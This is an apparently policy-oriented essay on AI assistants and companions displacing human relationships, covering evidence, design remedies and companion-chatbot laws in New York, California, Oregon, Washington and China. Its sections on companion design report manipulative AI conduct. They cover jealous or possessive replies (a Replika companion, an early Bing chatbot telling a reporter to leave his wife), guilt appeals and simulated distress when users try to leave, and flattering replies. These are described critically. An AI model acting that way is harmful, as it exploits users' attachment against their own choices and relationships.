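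People with few ties have the most to gain from a substitute, but they are also more likely to end up with no ties at all. Suppose each tie has a one in five chance of lapsing over some years because one side no longer needs the other. Someone with ten ties will lose two on average and is almost certain to keep several. Someone with two has a 4% chance of losing both, and someone with one has a 20% chance of being left with nobody. The real difference may be greater, because a person with little money or influence gives others fewer reasons to stay in touch. Smith observed that great lords enjoyed recalling their grand relations long after everyone else had forgotten theirs, but seldom welcomed a reminder from a poor cousin.

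Poverty and isolation still go together. OECD's *Inequalities in social connections* reports that people with low incomes, little education or no job are much more likely to lack social connections, as are people who live alone. In Europe, unemployed people and those on low incomes are about twice as likely as others to feel lonely, according to Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025). These patterns cannot show that people became isolated because they needed each other less.

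The case for unbundling would be much stronger if people who took their questions to AI still met as often as before, simply for pleasure, and if somebody reliably took over the duties that relatives and neighbours dropped. Norway's reform did ensure that somebody took over those duties. But in the two-week experiment, people who gave up their AI assistants reported seeing slightly more of others, which is mild evidence that using AI leads people to meet less often.

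The reply would be strongest with evidence that contact falls most among people who already had little, or that the sick and disabled get less help where AI use is common. Microfinance gives some reason to worry about this, because households in India that were unlikely to borrow lost ties and support when their neighbours no longer needed them. The reply would also be stronger if AI services became more expensive or worse once their users had nobody else to ask. Swedes can vote out a government that cuts home care, but a blind man whose app gets worse can only switch to another, if there is a good one, or call his sister, if they still talk regularly.

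## What design choices and rules could preserve these goods?

Each remedy for what AI does to relationships deals with only some of the losses. A better app might stop misreading a blind man's soup tins, but it would not keep his sister in touch with him. A franker chatbot gives better advice, and prompts to telephone a friend might reduce displacement (the fall in human contact that a technology causes), but neither fills a visiting rota. Preserving duties that last because people depend on one another probably requires changes in the group itself.

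### From a jealous chatbot back to its causes

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses 18 traits that could do harm and suggests causes and effects for the main ones. One of these is "high attachment anxiety", in which a companion acts needy or jealous. One Replika user reported that their companion "prefers I don't date anyone else but him". In 2023 an early Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he was not happy with his wife because he was really in love with the chatbot.

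Suppose a company compares versions of a companion by how long people keep chatting. The companion's model has learned from novels and online forums full of jealous lovers, so some of its replies sound jealous. When a user says she is leaving for supper with friends, a reply that sounds hurt keeps her chatting for another ten minutes, so the version that produces more of these replies scores higher. The company releases new versions too quickly to find out how users fare after six months. By then she is skipping suppers to spare the companion's feelings, and her friends have started to invite her less.

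The company could judge versions by something other than the time users spend with the companion, remove jealous examples from the training data, or follow users for longer before a release. It could also train the companion to give replies such as "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back," an example from Knox and colleagues.

Some users want a jealous companion, and Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues compare providing one to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. When a user has conflicting wishes like these, a company cannot tell from her clicks which matters more to her. It could ask her when she signs up how much time she wants to spend on the app, and remind her of her answer later.

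Knox and colleagues present all these links as hypotheses. One has experimental support. De Freitas reports that manipulative replies to a goodbye significantly increased engagement in a test on the general population. The original study found that these replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app. Nobody has tested whether jealous replies lead users to cancel plans with friends.

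De Freitas would keep the features that comfort users, such as constant availability and empathy, but remove the guilt appeals and simulated distress that apps use when someone tries to end a conversation. This seems a sensible place to start, because users who want comfort lose very little when they can leave without that pressure.

A ban on all expressions of vulnerability by machines would go too far. In 2020 Margaret Traeger and colleagues reported an experiment in which 51 groups of three people played a game with a small robot. When the robot admitted mistakes and made other vulnerable remarks, the people talked to one another about twice as much as when it did not. Such remarks can keep a lone user at her screen or help a group relax, so designers need to test how they affect contact between people.

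### Prompts, breaks and reminders

An assistant can suggest that a user talk to somebody, but such general advice is easy to ignore. Research on vaccination suggests that being specific helps. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported that employees were about 4 percentage points more likely to get a flu jab if a letter prompted them to write down the date and time they would go. A prompt to write down only the date had no clear effect. An assistant might therefore do better to suggest talking to the retired nurse in the user's congregation after Sunday's service than to recommend "reaching out".

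People also hesitate to make contact even when they want to. In 2024 Lara Aknin and Gillian Sandstrom found that fewer than a third of participants sent a message to an old friend, even though they had written it and had the friend's contact details. In one of their experiments, 53% of participants sent the message if they first spent three minutes messaging current friends, compared with 31% of those who first browsed social media. An assistant could easily suggest the same warm-up, but there is still no good evidence that prompts from AI assistants lead people to see more of each other months later.

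An assistant could also use its memory to encourage users to keep in touch with people. If it knows that a user's sister has an operation on Thursday, it could suggest calling her on Friday, though the sister may object to a company storing the date. The assistant should probably let the user decide what to say. In 2023 Bingjie Liu and colleagues asked 208 adults to imagine receiving a supportive message from a friend. Those told that the friend had used AI to improve it felt less satisfied with the friendship. Participants reacted similarly when another person had helped, apparently because they wanted the friend to have made the effort.

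The best-supported idea for offices is to let colleagues see one another's conversations with AI. In Chow's study of imagined tasks, this removed most of the drop in help-seeking. It is better suited to conversations about a shared presentation than to those about a private worry.

Several companies and governments favour reminders to take a break, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025. Experience with gambling suggests that such reminders do little for the heaviest users. In 2014 Michael Auer and colleagues studied a pop-up message that appeared after someone had played an online slot machine 1,000 times in a row. About nine times as many people stopped at that point as before the message was introduced, but they were only about 1% of those who saw it.

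Reminders that a chatbot is not human address deception, which is a different problem from attachment. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) argues that disclosure may do little because people can know they are talking to code and still feel attached. One user in a relationship with an AI companion wrote, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that reminders could even distress isolated users by stressing that their only source of comfort is not a person.

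### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model give emotional support while "helping the person find other sources of support in their life". It also says that people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they get something of value and not because they feel compelled.

In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, to say that the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". The company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In automated tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

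These figures show that training can quickly change what a model writes to someone who says she prefers it to people, but not whether she then sees more of anyone. The policies also deal mainly with emotional reliance, whereas the people who saw more of others during the two-week break from AI had mostly used ChatGPT for productivity. Neither company could sensibly apply its policy to every practical question, because users would find it very annoying to be told to ask a relative every time they wanted a recipe.

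### AI that works between people

Some tools could increase contact by introducing people to one another. They may not need sophisticated matching, because in the trial with first-year students, texting a randomly chosen classmate relieved loneliness but texting a supportive chatbot did not. In 2021 Julia Rohrer and colleagues reported an experiment that randomly assigned seats to 2,966 Hungarian pupils. Sitting side by side raised the chance that two pupils became friends from 15% to 22%. An app that brought the same few neighbours together every week might therefore do more good than one that searched a whole city for the best match. Trials of AI introductions would have to follow people long enough to see whether they kept meeting.

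Most companions serve one person at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that a system that cannot tell several people apart gives its user a reason to be alone with it. They recommend designing for groups, and mention Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together. Designing for groups is promising mainly because the robot seal in the New Zealand retirement home also gave residents something to talk about.

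The evidence for AI mediation is stronger. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that drafts a statement a divided group might accept, then revises it after members criticise it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun control online. When an AI system suggested more considerate wording to one person in a pair, the other person rated the conversation more highly, although neither changed their views on guns.

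These were strangers discussing politics. Two sisters who disagree about their father's care have forty years of history and will have to keep dealing with each other. An AI mediator that helped them agree might save their relationship, but it might also replace an aunt who would have mediated and might then have stayed to help with the care.

Using AI for paperwork could help the people who keep a congregation running. Nobody has run a trial of this with church treasurers, so the closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Paul Lukac and colleagues reported a trial in which 238 doctors used one of two AI note-taking tools or neither. One tool cut the time they spent writing notes by about a tenth, and the other made no clear difference.

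The earlier example of ten members and a visiting rota shows how much such help might have to achieve. Company from an AI was worth 30 to each member, and each contribution to the rota took 20 from the member who made it. Suppose software that arranges lifts and swaps turns reduces that 20 to 10. A member then nets 45 by staying and 52.5 by leaving, so she still leaves. If the software also reduces the burden of attending from 30 to 22, she nets 53 by staying, and the group survives.

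This approach makes it easier to belong to the group without making AI worse. It works best on tasks that nobody would miss, such as filling in insurance forms. But an organiser who phones everyone about the rota may also find out who is ill or worried, which she would not learn by sending an automatic message.

### What the new laws cover

Legislators have mostly regulated companion chatbots to prevent suicide, protect children or make sure users know they are talking to a machine. New York had an early law of this kind, described in Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). California followed with SB 243, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* compares these laws with China's and with newer laws in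 Oregon and Washington.

| Law | In force | Main requirements | Does it address displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | Protocols for suicidal users; reminders that the companion is not human | No |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Self-harm protocols and disclosure; for known minors, break reminders every three hours and no sexually explicit material | Only through the breaks |
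| China, interim measures | July 2026 | Ban on aiming to replace social interaction; limits on encouraging dependence; crisis intervention; extra protection for minors | Yes, for companion services |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Time limits for minors, safety plans, alerts to parents about self-harm | Partly, for minors |
| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Ban on 12 kinds of companion feature for minors | Partly, for minors |
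| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Protection against self-harm; for minors, limits on tactics such as simulated abandonment | Partly, for minors |

New York's newer law comes closest to addressing AI companions that draw users away from other people. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B*, companions may not encourage minors "to self-isolate", to keep their conversations secret or to avoid seeking help from appropriate adults. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, lists further bans on flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the AI has a relationship with the child. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the attorney general can sue for damages or to have a chatbot shut down.

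The same law bars outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions. That could discourage a chatbot from telling a boy he treated his friend badly, although a careful designer could have the chatbot explain how the friend might see the quarrel. Levy quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who says several of the categories are so broad or vague that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

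California's new law could reduce displacement mainly through time limits. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law. An April summary by the California State Senate also listed measures against sycophancy and isolation, but legislators later amended the bill.

China's limits on video games give some reason to doubt that time limits on chatbots would work. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues reported in 2023 that heavy play did not fall afterwards, in data covering more than 7 billion hours of play. They could not separate children's accounts from adults', so some children may have played less. Even if a limit did reduce a child's chatbot use, she might spend the freed time alone if no one else were free.

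### China's ban on replacing social contact

China issued its measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not design a service to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also must not cater to users so excessively that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

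Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey as part of the official reasoning for the rules. Over 20% of the more than 8,500 minors surveyed said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people.

Regulators may struggle to enforce the most ambitious parts of the rules. A company can say that its goal is entertainment even if some of its users stop seeing their friends. A regulator would have to prove that excessive catering damaged someone's relationships, but researchers who followed users for a year could not establish cause and effect. Just Security also notes that emotional dependence has no category of its own in the safety assessment that providers must file.

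The one national law aimed at displacement excludes work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. This exempts useful products, but it also leaves out much of the use that seems to cause displacement, because the best evidence of displacement comes from people who used a general-purpose assistant mainly for productivity.

Most fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan when a violation harms someone's life or health. These are small sums in a market worth an estimated 50 billion yuan in 2025. Companies have more to fear from regulators suspending a service or app stores refusing to list it, and the largest ones acted before anyone forced them to. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its customised AI characters on 30 June. Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with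 about 166 million, closed theirs around the deadline.

ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, built around companion characters. Many smaller apps also stayed open. So far the rules seem to have moved companionship out of the largest assistants more than they have reduced it. Nobody has yet published evidence on whether people who lost their companions then saw more of their friends.

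ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when she lost him. China's regulations require advance notice when a service closes, but Doubao and Qwen users got only about ten days. Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a closure plan when they launch a companion. They also suggest giving companions a happy way to leave, like the Tamagotchi virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and moved away.

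### Making it easier to belong

Governments and charities can also support groups directly. In San Francisco, Julene Johnson and colleagues randomly assigned 12 senior centres, with 390 participants, to start a choir at once or wait six months. They reported in 2020 that loneliness fell and interest in life rose more among people in the choirs than among those still waiting, but memory and physical strength did not improve more in the choirs than in the waiting group. A council could fund such a choir, or repair a church hall that anyone can use, without paying for worship.

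A choir does not necessarily create a duty to visit the sick. Where that duty has already lapsed, a paid service like Norway's home care may replace it more reliably than a choir would.

Shared free time is harder to preserve. In 2014 Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim examined the moods of about half a million Americans and found that unemployed people's moods improved at weekends nearly as much as workers' did. People without jobs have time off all week, so they probably enjoy weekends because their friends and relatives are free too. Someone who gives up her AI assistant for a Wednesday evening gains much less if everyone she knows is busy.

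A family or congregation can agree to set aside an hour without phones or AI. This doesn't require a law like the old Sunday closing rules, which burdened people who had never agreed to them. In an experiment that Ryan Dwyer and colleagues reported in 2018, about 300 people ate with friends or family, with their phones either on the table or out of reach. Those with phones on the table were more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less. Nobody has tested whether a weekly supper without phones or AI keeps a congregation together.

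Groups could also make joining easier. In a trial reported in 2022, Tegan Cruwys and colleagues randomly assigned 174 young Australians with depression and loneliness to cognitive behavioural therapy or to a five-session programme that helped them build ties to groups. Loneliness fell substantially with both treatments. But in Iannaccone's model of strict churches, easy entry lets in casual members, who dilute the benefits the others produce. A congregation might reduce that problem by letting newcomers come to supper for several months before asking them to join the rota. This might keep people who need time to commit, though nobody seems to have compared it with giving newcomers duties immediately.

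### Adults who like things as they are

One objection to rules for adults is that lonely people can decide for themselves. Song Wenxin, a video designer, told the Associated Press that she relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. She suspects that the government wants women to spend less time with virtual partners so that they have more children. The published rules contain no such aim, but a state that decides which relationships count as real can easily use that power for other purposes.

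The objection is strong against a ban on AI companions but much weaker against a ban on guilt appeals, because those appeals mostly stop people from doing what they have already chosen to do. Just Security calls for the United States to regulate emotional dependency at all ages, but concedes that what is harmless comfort for one person may be dependency for another. Regulators can avoid most of that difficulty with rules about how a product responds when someone tries to leave, because they can test the product without judging the user's life.

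When users could choose between chatbots, slightly more than half preferred a flattering one. If only one company made its chatbot franker, it could lose some users to a rival. A rule for the whole industry would reduce that disadvantage, though people could still run a flattering model on their own computers. Companies could make frankness the default and let adults change it, which would respect adults' choice without assuming that everyone wants praise.

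In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe a deeper obstacle, which they call the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". People use companions to feel less lonely, but a company can earn more from users who remain lonely and dependent. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. The company earns $120 if the companion helps a user make friends and she cancels after six months, but $480 if she stays for two years.

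A company's incentive to keep users talking depends on its business model. A subscriber pays the same whether she sends 100 messages a month or 3,000, and the extra messages use more computing power, so the company gains from keeping her subscription but not from having her chat more. Advertising rewards extra time, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Muldoon and Parke leave general-purpose models out of their argument because the incentives differ. They also blame cuts to public care, which rules about chatbots would not reverse, for leaving lonely people with few alternatives.

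Making AI less convenient can also backfire. In the ten-member example, people left the group whenever the net value of AI company to them was more than 12.5. If time limits and pop-ups reduced that value from 30 to 20, all ten would still leave, and each would be worse off by 10. The limits would keep people in the group only if they cut the value below 12.5, which would be very hard on people who had no group to return to.

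An obligation requires someone who expects something and has a claim to it. A woman who spends two hours on an app owes nobody anything new afterwards. If she agrees to sit with a sick neighbour on Tuesdays, he will expect her, and she can use an assistant to arrange a lift.
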